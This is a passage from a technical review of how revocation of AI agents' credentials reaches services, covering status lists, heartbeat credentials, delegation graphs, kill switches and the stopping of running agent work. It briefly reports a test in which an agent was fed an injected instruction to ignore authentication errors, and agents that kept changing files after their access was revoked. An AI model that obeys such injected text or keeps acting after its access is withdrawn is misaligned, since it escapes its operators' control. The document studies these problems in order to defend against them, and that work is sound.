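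If services don't cache introspection answers, a million agents that each make one call a second will generate a million queries a second. Caching each answer for 30 seconds reduces this to about 33,000 queries a second. Introspection is harder than OCSP to hand over to a content delivery network (CDN), because the issuer has to authenticate each service that asks and may give different services different answers. Without authentication, an attacker could submit guesses until one turned out to be a valid token.

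### Publishing a status list

A status list works more like a CRL. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a standard called the Bitstring Status List for digital credentials such as licences and memberships. Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, describe a similar design that also covers OAuth tokens. When the issuer creates a token, it includes the address of a list and a position in it. A service then takes four steps:

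1. Check the token's own signature and expiry time.
2. Download the list, or use a stored copy that is still fresh enough.
3. Check the list's signature, address and expiry time.
4. Read the value at the token's position, where 0 means valid and 1 means revoked.

With two bits per token, the issuer can also mark a token as suspended. The issuer could use this to pause an agent while investigating unusual activity, an option that website certificates lack.

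A one-bit list for a million tokens takes 125 kB before compression, however many of them the issuer has revoked. Looker and colleagues compare the compressed size with a list of the revoked tokens' identifiers, which is roughly what a CRL contains:

| Share of a million tokens revoked | Status list | List of identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.2 KB | 16.4 KB |
| 1% | 13.7 KB | 157.7 KB |
| 50% | 122.1 KB | 7.6 MB |

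The 122.1 KB figure uses 1,024-byte kilobytes, so it equals the full 125,000 bytes. A mass revocation would therefore be much less of a problem than it was for GlobalSign after Heartbleed. The issuer also doesn't need the full public inventory that CRLite requires, because each token contains its own position.

Status lists also protect privacy better than introspection, because downloading a list doesn't reveal which token the service is checking. An issuer could defeat this protection by giving every token its own list, but a service that handles many tokens might notice. A list may also reveal roughly how many tokens an issuer has created and how often it revokes them. Looker and colleagues suggest adding decoy entries to hide these figures.

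Like a CRL, a status list can be out of date. The issuer states how long a service should wait before fetching a new one. One example in the draft uses 43,200 seconds (12 hours), which would be too long to be useful for tokens that last an hour.

The delay also depends on when the service starts counting a list's age. Suppose an issuer signs a new list every 15 minutes. A service that downloads one just before the next is due and keeps it for 15 minutes could miss a revocation for almost half an hour. Looker and colleagues still recommend counting from the download, because it spreads out the requests. For critical uses, they suggest counting from signing, which limits the delay to a little over 15 minutes.

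### Sending revocations to services

An issuer can also tell services about a revocation as soon as it happens. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, has a system for this called the Shared Signals Framework, in which a service subscribes to events from an issuer or a company's login system. A companion specification, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines events such as the end of a session or a change to a credential. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the framework as a way to spread revocations in near real time.

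The closest equivalent on the web is Chrome's CRLSet. A certificate authority doesn't know which browsers will receive its certificates, but an agent's issuer knows which services have subscribed.

With this approach, a service cannot distinguish a lost event from no event. If a subscription fails, the service may go on accepting revoked tokens without seeing an error, which is in effect soft-fail, even if nobody chose it. A service can reduce the risk by requesting test events or by accepting only tokens that expire soon. It must also act on each event it receives; *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) treats delivery as only part of revocation.

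In Ganesan's proposed authenticator, the agent's side also subscribes to events. If a company's login system revokes an agent's access, the authenticator destroys the agent's keys. The agent then can't get new tokens, even for services that don't receive events. A service that verifies tokens locally would still accept existing ones until they expired. The design also has a counter that must rise each time the agent authenticates. If it doesn't rise, someone may have copied the key, so the service revokes the credential, which could reveal a theft that nobody had noticed.

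### Refusing to renew

An issuer can also end access by refusing to renew a short-lived token. Services that verify tokens locally already check the expiry time, so they don't need new software.

A million agents renewing their tokens every five minutes would make about 3,300 requests a second. If each agent renewed halfway through the token's life, as a careful website does with a short-lived certificate, the rate would double to about 6,700. That is less than half the OCSP load that reached Let's Encrypt's own servers, so a large issuer could probably manage it. But for each renewal, the issuer must create a new token and check that the agent still has permission.

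Issuers may be tempted to grant longer access for long tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that agents' tasks may run for a long time, and that the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) explains how agents can request refresh tokens. Under MCP guidance, an agent must not assume that it will receive one, because the issuer decides. An issuer that grants one must also cancel it when access ends.

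*Identity Management for Agentic AI* argues that time limits alone work poorly for fast agents, and suggests limiting the number of operations instead. A thief who steals a token good for 100 calls can make at most 100 calls, even if a service learns of the revocation late. But if the token works at several services, they need a shared counter, which requires the network connection that local verification was meant to avoid.

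### A stolen token used once a second

Suppose an issuer revokes a stolen token just after creating it, and the thief uses the token once a second. The table shows the most calls the thief can make after the revocation.

| How the service checks | Longest delay | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, no status check | 60 minutes | 3,600 |
| One-hour token, status list refreshed every 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 900 |
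| Five-minute token, renewal refused | 5 minutes | 300 |
| Introspection, answers stored for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 |

The status-list figure assumes that the service counts the 15 minutes from signing. With the simpler method, the thief could make almost 1,800 calls. A pushed event that arrives in two seconds would allow only about two calls, but if the event never arrived, the total would be 3,600 again. Agents can also make far more than one call a second, and at ten calls a second every figure in the last column would be ten times as large.

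These delays begin when the issuer revokes the token. In the Drift thefts, 12 days passed between the first known theft and the revocation, long enough for more than a million calls at one a second. A company that takes days to notice a theft gains little from replacing a 15-minute status list with 30-second introspection. Tokens that expire after five minutes might have helped more, because the thieves would have had to keep renewing the stolen ones, and the issuer could have noticed the renewals or refused them.

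### When the issuer is unreachable

| Mechanism | What happens during an issuer outage |
|---|---|
| Introspection | Stored answers run out, and the service must choose between soft-fail and hard-fail |
| Status list | The service can use its stored list until the list expires, and should then refuse the token |
| Pushed events | The service accepts tokens as usual but doesn't learn of new revocations |
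| Five-minute tokens | The service works normally, but agents can't renew and lose access within five minutes |

Richer doesn't specify what a service should do when an issuer fails to answer an introspection query, so each service has to decide. Looker and colleagues favour hard-fail, meaning that a service should reject a token whose status it cannot establish. Their signed list is also less likely to be unavailable, because a CDN can deliver it while the issuer's servers are down.

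Short-lived tokens always hard-fail, meaning that an agent that can't renew its token loses access. If the token issuer were down for 45 minutes, the length of Let's Encrypt's halt in December 2025, every agent using five-minute tokens would lose access for at least 40 minutes.

A service could decide for each action how fresh its revocation information must be. A mail service sees each request, so it might let the receipts assistant open a single email using a 15-minute-old list, but require a live answer before the assistant sends or deletes anything. A browser can't do this because it has to accept or refuse a certificate before it knows what the user will do on the site. This policy is an inference from advice by Richer and by Looker and colleagues that sensitive uses need fresher information.

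A rule that takes the amount of data into account would be safer than one that only separates reading from writing, because the Drift thieves did most of their damage by reading. During an outage, the mail service might allow 20 more emails per token, which could be enough for the assistant to finish its task but not enough for a thief to copy the whole mailbox. A thief might also cause the outage, so a service should soft-fail only for actions that it could tolerate from a thief.

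### What proposals for agents require

The authorization specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) treats an MCP server as an ordinary OAuth service. The server accepts tokens, and a separate authorization server issues them. The specification recommends short-lived tokens but does not cover how the authorization server works internally. Two MCP servers could therefore both follow it yet differ greatly in how long they accept a withdrawn token, for example if one used introspection on every call and the other verified hour-long tokens locally.

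Authorization is also optional in the Model Context Protocol. An MCP server that runs on the user's computer should get its credentials from its local settings instead of using the protocol's authorization process. If that credential is an API key with no expiry date, someone has to cancel the key at the service that issued it.

Other proposals would give agents certificates and reuse the web's revocation methods. These are individual drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which the IETF has not endorsed. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) requires services to check each agent's certificate using OCSP or a CRL, and to refuse the agent if the check fails. Services should repeat the OCSP check on every interaction, and CAs should update their OCSP responses within 60 seconds of a revocation. Agents that run permanently could have certificates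 lasting 90 to 365 days.

If services checked for revocation at every interaction, a million agents each making one call a second would generate about seven times as many queries as Let's Encrypt's OCSP service handled at its peak. An outage at a responder would also stop every agent whose certificate depended on it.

Sharif also recommends supporting stapling, which could undermine the 60-second rule because a thief with the agent's key could replay an old "good" answer. The answers would therefore have to expire within about a minute.

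The same draft describes an optional "kill switch", a web address that an authorised person can use to stop an agent. The platform that runs the agent must halt it at once and should then notify the CA. If the kill switch is unreachable, the platform must treat the agent as revoked. This works well against an agent that misbehaves on its own platform, but a thief who has copied the key can use it in software running elsewhere, and only revoking the certificate would stop them. Attackers can also stop the agent by taking the kill switch offline. Sharif advises hosting it separately from the agent and making it highly available.

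An earlier draft, Sharif's *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (2026), relies more on expiry. Its certificates last one hour by default and can be set to last from five minutes to 24 hours. Sharif argues that CRLs updated hourly or daily are too slow for agents that take thousands of actions a minute, so the draft adds CRLs refreshed at least every 60 seconds, along with OCSP. It also proposes public logs of agent certificates, which could provide the kind of inventory that CRLite uses.

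Each APKI certificate also includes a trust score from 0 to 100, which falls over time and is meant as a soft form of revocation. At a typical rate of two points an hour, a one-hour certificate would expire before the score changed much. The score rises by 0.5 to 2 points after each successful operation, so a thief who used a stolen key without being noticed could raise it. The falling score is better at removing idle agents than at stopping stolen credentials.

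*Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026) proposes short-lived tokens instead of certificates. Each token contains a digital fingerprint of the human instruction that started the task.

The table separates adopted standards from proposals as of December 2026.

| Mechanism | Status | How a service learns of a revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection | IETF standard since 2015 | Asks the issuer |
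| Bitstring Status List | W3C Recommendation since May 2025 | Looks up a published list |
| Token Status List | IETF working-group draft, approved and awaiting publication | Looks up a published list |
| MCP authorization | Published specification, optional to use | Depends on the issuer and the service |
| Global Token Revocation | Individual draft | Needs another mechanism, because only the issuer gets the request |
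| X.509 agent profile | Individual draft | OCSP or a CRL |
| APKI | Individual draft, April version expired in October 2026 | Expiry, CRLs and OCSP |
| ACAP | Individual draft, March version expired in September 2026 | Mainly expiry |

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes a way to revoke credentials even when a service has no connection to the issuer. It is designed for a parent agent that creates sub-agents and gives them parts of a task. If an operator stops the parent, its sub-agents may carry on with tokens that are still valid. Under this scheme, they need regular proof that the parent is still running:

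1. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a short message called a heartbeat, which contains the number of the current ten-second period.
2. The parent sends the heartbeat to its sub-agents.
3. When a sub-agent calls a service, the service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs this number together with the latest heartbeat.
4. The service checks both signatures, using a stored copy of the parent's public key, and refuses the call if the heartbeat is more than three periods old.

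A sub-agent can therefore keep working for up to 40 seconds after its parent stops. The service accepts a heartbeat up to 30 seconds old, and counting in whole periods can add another ten seconds. Any delay in the service's clock adds to this. The heartbeat is in effect a compulsory staple that lasts for seconds and is signed by the parent instead of the issuer.

Deochake tested the scheme on a single workstation. With ten-second heartbeats, the service accepted a sub-agent for 39.2 seconds after the parent stopped, just within the limit of 40. With two-second heartbeats, it accepted the sub-agent for 7.8 seconds, against a limit of eight. In one test with three levels of agents, the lowest agent kept its access for 8.16 seconds, slightly over the limit. Deochake counts this as a pass without explaining the difference.

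In another experiment, five agents running the language model GPT-4o-mini worked on software tasks in an isolated test environment. After Deochake stopped the agent in charge, agents with one-hour OAuth tokens made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds measured, and their tokens were still valid. Agents that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. In a separate test, an agent received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue. It tried ten more times, and the service refused every call.

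Deochake reports that heartbeats are a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, based on comparing their 40 seconds with a one-hour token that nobody checks for revocation. Compared with a five-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold. Introspection with answers stored for 30 seconds would be slightly faster than heartbeats as long as the service could reach the issuer. The advantage of heartbeats is that they also work when the service can't reach the issuer.

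In exchange, the parent has to stay connected to its sub-agents. If heartbeats stop arriving for 40 seconds, legitimate agents lose access too. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of attempts, but a complete break in the connection would stop everything. The parent can send heartbeats in advance to cover a planned break, but its sub-agents could then keep using them after the parent stopped sending more. The service also needs an accurate clock, since the exposure window grew to 70 seconds when its clock was 30 seconds slow.

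The parent's signing key also has to stay secret. Anyone who stole it could produce heartbeats indefinitely, and services would need a network connection to learn that they should stop trusting it. Deochake therefore assumes that secure hardware protects the key. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) likewise describes the time limit as conditional on assumptions about timing and keys.

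Revoking a single sub-agent looks harder than Deochake suggests. Deochake proposes withholding heartbeats from it while its siblings continue to receive them. But the parent signs the same heartbeat for all of them, so a revoked sub-agent could keep working if it intercepted a copy or a sibling passed one on. To be sure of stopping one sub-agent, the operator might have to stop the parent and all the other sub-agents.

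Adoption could also cause a problem the web has already had with Must-Staple. Deochake suggests giving OAuth tokens a long formal lifetime, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeat would limit their use. However, services that verify ordinary OAuth tokens normally ignore fields they don't recognise. A service without the heartbeat check could accept a stolen token for the full 24 hours, enough for 86,400 calls at one call a second. Issuers would so need to confirm that every service enforced heartbeats before lengthening token lifetimes.

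## When has a revocation taken effect across delegated agents and tools?

An issuer can record a revocation well before relying parties enforce it. For example, three browsers still accepted Huston's certificate about two days after he revoked it. Revoking an agent's credentials may have to take effect in more places, because the agent can share its authority with other agents and start jobs that continue without it.

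### From the issuer's record to a prevented action

Suppose a company's agents reach their tools through eight gateways, and each gateway keeps its own record of what every agent may do. If the company withdraws one agent's access, its login system sends out a signed event, and all eight gateways need to update their records. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang split this process into six stages:

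| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has put a signed event in a queue that survives a restart |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the event |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the event |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the credential and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No action under the credential has taken effect during a set period afterwards |

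They count a revocation as complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold. C5 needs its own evidence, such as a check of the files and databases the agent could have changed, because a gateway's replies may not match what happened.

Evidence from C0 to C3 can't show that a revocation is complete. After the issuer records the revocation and the receiver stores it, every gateway might refuse the agent's calls, or one gateway might lose its connection and let a call through. The records up to C3 are identical in both cases, so someone who sees only those records can't tell which one happened.

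The proof does not apply if gateways stop accepting credentials by default. With five-minute tokens, the issuer knows without any receipts that no gateway will admit a new call after the last token expires, provided the gateways' clocks are right. Calls already under way may still finish.

OAuth's revocation standard allows for a revocation reaching some servers later than others. The Global Token Revocation draft lets an issuer send a notice when it has finished, but Liu, Yu and Zhang point out that the notice covers only the issuer's own work. Similarly, a web CA knows when it has published a revocation list, but browsers don't confirm to the CA that they have received it.

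### One broken link

Liu, Yu and Zhang set up 16 cloud servers to test the effect of a broken link. Eight ran gateways. The others ran the login system Keycloak and its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that made the calls, and a controller that could break a link. Each receiver passed revocations on to four of the gateways.

In each of 30 blocks, the researchers revoked an agent's access and then attempted 225 calls, each of which would create one file or database row. They did this first with every link working, then with one receiver cut off from its four gateways, and finally after repairing the link. While cut off, the receiver could still receive, store and acknowledge events from Keycloak.

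When every link worked, no calls took effect. When the link was broken, 112 of the 225 calls took effect in every block, creating 56 files and 56 database rows. No calls took effect after the repair. A second full run on newly set-up servers gave the same numbers.

The share of calls that got through, 49.78%, depends on the experiment's layout, so it is not an estimate of how often revocations fail. The researchers divided the calls almost evenly among the gateways, about 28 each, so the four gateways that had not received the revocation let through 112. If the broken link had served only one of those gateways, about 28 calls would have got through, or about 12%. Repeating the experiment shows that the set-up behaves consistently, but does not measure how often such links break in real companies.

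A gateway that never receives a revocation will, unsurprisingly, go on accepting the credential. Nothing looked wrong to the sender, because in every block the receiver had stored the event and reported success.

A backup delivery route might not have helped. Keycloak can push events to a receiver or let the receiver collect them, but once a receiver acknowledges a pushed event, Keycloak no longer holds it for collection. The event would have to stay pending until the gateways confirmed it, or the gateways would need another source to check.

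The researchers simulated 1,000 gateways to compare ways of recovering missed revocation events. When the direct route to a fifth of the gateways failed, a system that also let gateways get missing events from each other and from a shared log allowed 0.9 calls per gateway after the revocation. A system that only checked a log at intervals allowed 50.5. With half the routes blocked, the first system allowed 1.7 calls per gateway, but it sent 9.5 messages per gateway, which exceeded the researchers' preset limit of 8.1. The simulation used simplified models of each method, so the ranking is more informative than the exact figures.

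### The same fault with a live agent

The calls in the main experiment came from a fixed list, but a real agent can react to a refusal by trying another tool, changing its plan or giving up. Liu, Yu and Zhang therefore ran an existing agent from the MCPMark benchmark, which used the language model GPT-4.1 mini, on ten file and database tasks. They revoked the agent's access after its first tool call and let it continue only after the receivers had verified the event. Each task ran twice with normal delivery and twice with the fault.

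| | Normal delivery | Broken link |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent made later calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The 145 changes came from 16 of the 20 runs with the fault. In the other four, the agent made no changes even though the broken link allowed them. The number of calls differed partly because the agent often stopped soon after a refusal. The agent also did its tasks poorly, passing the benchmark's own check in only 4 of the 60 runs across all conditions. The test is therefore good evidence that an agent can keep changing things after a revocation that looks successful, but weak evidence of how many changes a more capable agent would make.

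The researchers also wrote a monitor that collects evidence for all six stages and reports a revocation as complete, partly enforced, uncertain or violated. If a call has already taken effect, a late receipt from the gateway doesn't remove the violation. They tested the monitor on eight cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that accepted C3 as proof wrongly passed all of the other seven, and a rule that accepted C4 wrongly passed five. The monitor classified all eight correctly, though the researchers had chosen the cases themselves.

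The monitor covers only the gateways and calls on its list. For example, it could not have warned Vercel about the token Context.ai held unless someone had already known about that connection.

### Which agents should lose access?

The gateway experiment had one agent and one source of authority. In larger systems, several agents may give the same permission to a shared specialist, and withdrawing one grant should not necessarily stop the specialist's work for the others.

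Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, describe such a system as a graph. Each arrow is a delegation from one agent to another, and a root is a source of authority that relying parties already trust, such as a user. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of delegations leads to it from a root. Revoking a delegation should remove exactly the agents that lose every such path. If reach(G) is the set of agents that a root can reach in graph G, then revoking delegation e should remove

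reach(G) − reach(G without e).

Suppose a user gives agents A and B permission to read a receipts folder. Both pass this permission to a document agent, C, which passes it to a translation agent, D. When one of these grants is withdrawn, a cascade revokes the permission of the agent that received it and of every agent below that one. The table compares this with the correct result.

| Delegation withdrawn | Agents that should lose access | Agents a cascade revokes |
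|---|---|---|
| User to A | A | A, C and D |
| A to C | None | C and D |
| C to D | D | D |
| A to C and B to C | C and D | C and D |

If A withdraws its delegation to C, the path from the user through B still supports both C and D. The cascade removes them anyway, which is over-revocation. This interrupts legitimate work and could make operators reluctant to revoke, as DigiCert was when its customers faced outages.

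Under-revocation is the opposite error. Suppose B isn't involved and D belongs to another company. When A withdraws its delegation, both C and D should lose access. But if A's company can cascade the revocation only through its own systems, C loses access and D keeps it.

Web browsers largely avoid this error because they check the whole chain. A browser that knows an intermediate certificate has been revoked should refuse every certificate below it, whoever holds them. As with agents, there can be more than one path, because two CAs can certify the same intermediate key and a browser needs only one valid chain. But CAs set up these arrangements in advance, while agents can create new delegations during a single task.

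Liu, Yu and Jiang tested their rule on records from LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single delegation. The cascade gave the right result in 35.7% of them, and a cascade confined to one organisation in 49.0%. The confined version failed in all 880 cases where an agent in another organisation should have lost access.

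The researchers designed these workflows, so the percentages don't show how common the errors are in practice. They also extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers, and 31 of those graphs had a component with more than one parent. This suggests that shared components are common in such software, but the code alone doesn't show which connections would carry separate permissions.

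### Why simultaneous revocations need one calculation

If A and B both withdraw their delegations to C, then C and D have no path left. A system that calculates each withdrawal separately would still let C and D keep their access, because each calculation treats the other delegation as intact. Both calculations give an empty list of agents to revoke, so combining the lists gives an empty list too.

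The system must instead remove both arrows from the graph, then check which agents the user can still reach. It can also handle the withdrawals one at a time, as long as it updates the graph in between. The danger is that two servers handle them at the same moment, each with a copy of the graph that still contains the other delegation. This could easily happen in an emergency, when an operator withdraws many delegations at once.

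Liu, Yu and Jiang tested random graphs of 80 agents, withdrawing two to four delegations to a shared agent at once. Combining the separate results for each withdrawal missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 cases, and missed five in the worst case.

### What the rule assumes

Under the VERA rule, an agent can keep running as long as any one path survives. That suits a specialist that several agents can hire independently. But a payment agent that needs approval from both a user and the finance department should stop when either approval is withdrawn, and VERA's calculation would leave it running. The researchers say such policies need a different rule.

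The rule also applies to only one kind of request. If someone has stolen C's key, the operator should revoke everything C holds, whoever granted it, and stop C even if B still trusts it.

A relying party also needs reliable information about the graph. In VERA, the organisations behind both agents sign each delegation, and each agent's organisation signs a complete list of the delegations that the agent has accepted. A service can then check a revocation without asking a central registry, and an issuer can't hide a surviving path. For 2,000 agents, finding which ones to revoke took about 2 milliseconds and checking the signatures took about half a second. A service would do this once per revocation, not on every call. However, the signatures don't help a service that hasn't yet received notice of the revocation.

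To decide what a revocation should stop, a system needs a record of who granted each agent's authority, as well as what each agent may do today. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a scheduled data export. An organisation has authorised a manager agent, which has authorised a second agent to run the export. The organisation then revokes the manager's grant before the export starts. The export should stop if the second agent's authority came only from the manager, but may continue if the organisation had also authorised that agent directly. Until the revocation, the two agents have the same access in both cases, so a record of their access alone doesn't show whether the export should stop.

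The number of possible histories grows very quickly with the number of agents. At least 35 trillion different histories can give ten agents the same access today but could leave them with different access after a later series of revocations. Storing the right history still takes little space. By the formula Choi and colleagues derive, 1,000 agents with one permission need about a million bits, or 125 kB.

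Language models should not keep this record. Choi and colleagues gave four models 16 pairs of cases in which the same revocation called for opposite decisions. When the models saw only a short extract of the events, which could leave out an important grant, they got both answers right in at most 2 of the 16. When a trusted program also gave them the correct decision, they got both right in at least 15. An ordinary program should therefore make the decision and enforce it.

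Another option is to revoke individual permissions instead of agents. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), each permission traces back through its parent permissions to a user's grant, and revoking one also revokes everything derived from it. If C held separate permissions from A and B, revoking the one from A should leave the one from B intact. C would then have to show which permission it was using for each job, which becomes important when a job is already queued.

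### Work already under way

Suppose the receipts assistant schedules an expense report to be emailed at six o'clock, and its user disconnects the assistant at noon. The issuer revokes the token and the assistant's program stops, but the mail service may still have the scheduled message. If so, it will send the report unless it checks the assistant's authority again first.

Telling an agent to stop often doesn't end its work either. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several agent frameworks. CrewAI has time limits but no command to stop or cancel. The OpenAI Agents SDK can cancel some running tools but not synchronous ones, which make the program wait until they finish. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message continue. Under the Model Context Protocol, a client can ask to cancel a task, but the receiver may ignore the request.

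Older server software has the same weakness. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of servers. He paused a request just after it passed its permission check, then deleted the permission. Kubernetes refused a new request, but the paused one went through in all 30 trials when he released it. When he added another permission check after the pause, none of the 30 paused requests went through, and all 30 requests that still had permission succeeded. A very small gap remained because the extra check and the storage step did not happen at exactly the same moment.

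He found a similar gap in Kafka, which stores streams of messages on several servers. Even after every server had applied a revocation, a write that one of them had approved earlier could still go through. In the gateway experiment's terms, Kafka had reached C4 but not C5.

Santos-Grueiro fixed this by blocking new writes under the old permission and waiting for earlier ones to finish before reporting success. Both steps were necessary, because the old write could still get through in all eight tests of each step alone. Using both steps reduced Kafka's throughput by 15 to 19% in his tests. A request that hangs would also delay confirmation of the revocation.

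He paused the requests deliberately, so these results show that late actions are possible, but not how often they happen. The problem is milder on the web. A browser usually checks a certificate when it opens a connection, so an open connection can outlast a revocation, but it normally ends with the visit. An agent's scheduled job might run days after the revocation.

### Accounting for everything an authority started

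A rule for one service can't settle a task that spreads across several. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, define a state called root-scoped quiescence. A system reaches it when no new action can take effect under a withdrawn authority, and the system has accounted for everything that it had accepted earlier. Work under other authorities can continue. Their method has five steps:

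1. The issuer retires the current version of the user's authorisation and grants nothing more under it.
2. Each service that can carry out an action sets up a "fence", after which it refuses any attempt under the retired version.
3. Each service lists the actions that it accepted before its fence, and the services match every message sent between them with its outcome.
4. A shared job may continue if it has another valid source of authority, but the system must explicitly switch the job to that source without widening what it may do.
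5. A checker reports the authority as quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate.

The services have to match messages because two of them can each correctly report that they have no work left while a job is in transit between them. The explicit switch deals with a gap in a rule like VERA's. When A withdraws its delegation to C, C keeps its access through B, but that access alone shouldn't let C finish a job that A gave it. Someone with authority through B would have to approve the job.

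Zhu and Wang tested the method in 17 cases on a local system. In the most informative ones, a worker program had already scheduled an action before the controller tried to stop it:

| Response | Cases | Was the late action accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | 2 | Yes, in both |
| Retire the authority at the issuer | 1 | Yes |
| Retire the authority and fence the service | 2 | No |
| The same, followed by a restart or an attempt from a program with old data | 2 | No |

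In the first two cases, the worker had acknowledged the cancellation before its action went through. Retiring the authority at the issuer did not stop the late action, so the comparison shows that the fence did. All 17 cases ended as the researchers had predicted, and a separately written checker confirmed this. The checker also rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide errors.

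These were small tests of the method's logic, with harmless actions and no outside services. A real deployment would need every service to list its pending work and set up a fence. If any service can't do both, the checker must report "indeterminate", possibly forever, because a service with no work left may look exactly like one with a job still waiting. Many existing tools may not meet these requirements. Santos-Grueiro followed a safety control through 20 operations, from the original service to the tool built on top of it, and found that the tool preserved the control in only 11.

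Quiescence also doesn't undo completed actions. If the mail service sent the expense report before its fence was in place, the report stays sent, and the service only has to record that it accepted the job before then.

### Agents that come back

An agent may already be switched off when someone revokes the authority it depends on. If it restarts a week later with a stored credential, a service that checks only that credential may accept it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* therefore requires services to check an agent's whole line of descent at each protected action. If anyone has revoked an ancestor, the agent needs a new grant from an independent source.

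Restoring an old version of an agent can cause a similar problem. Suppose a company revokes version 1 of an agent, replaces it with version 2, and later restores version 1 because version 2 has a bug. If services recognise the agent by its code, the restored copy could regain its old permissions and a spending limit that version 1 had already used up. The proposal gives every restored copy a new identity, requires a new authorisation decision, and does not reset the amount already spent.

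Restoring a web server from a backup may also restore a revoked certificate. But a browser with current revocation data will refuse it, because the revocation applies to the certificate's serial number. Agent systems can get the same protection by attaching permissions to a unique credential instead of to the agent's name or code.
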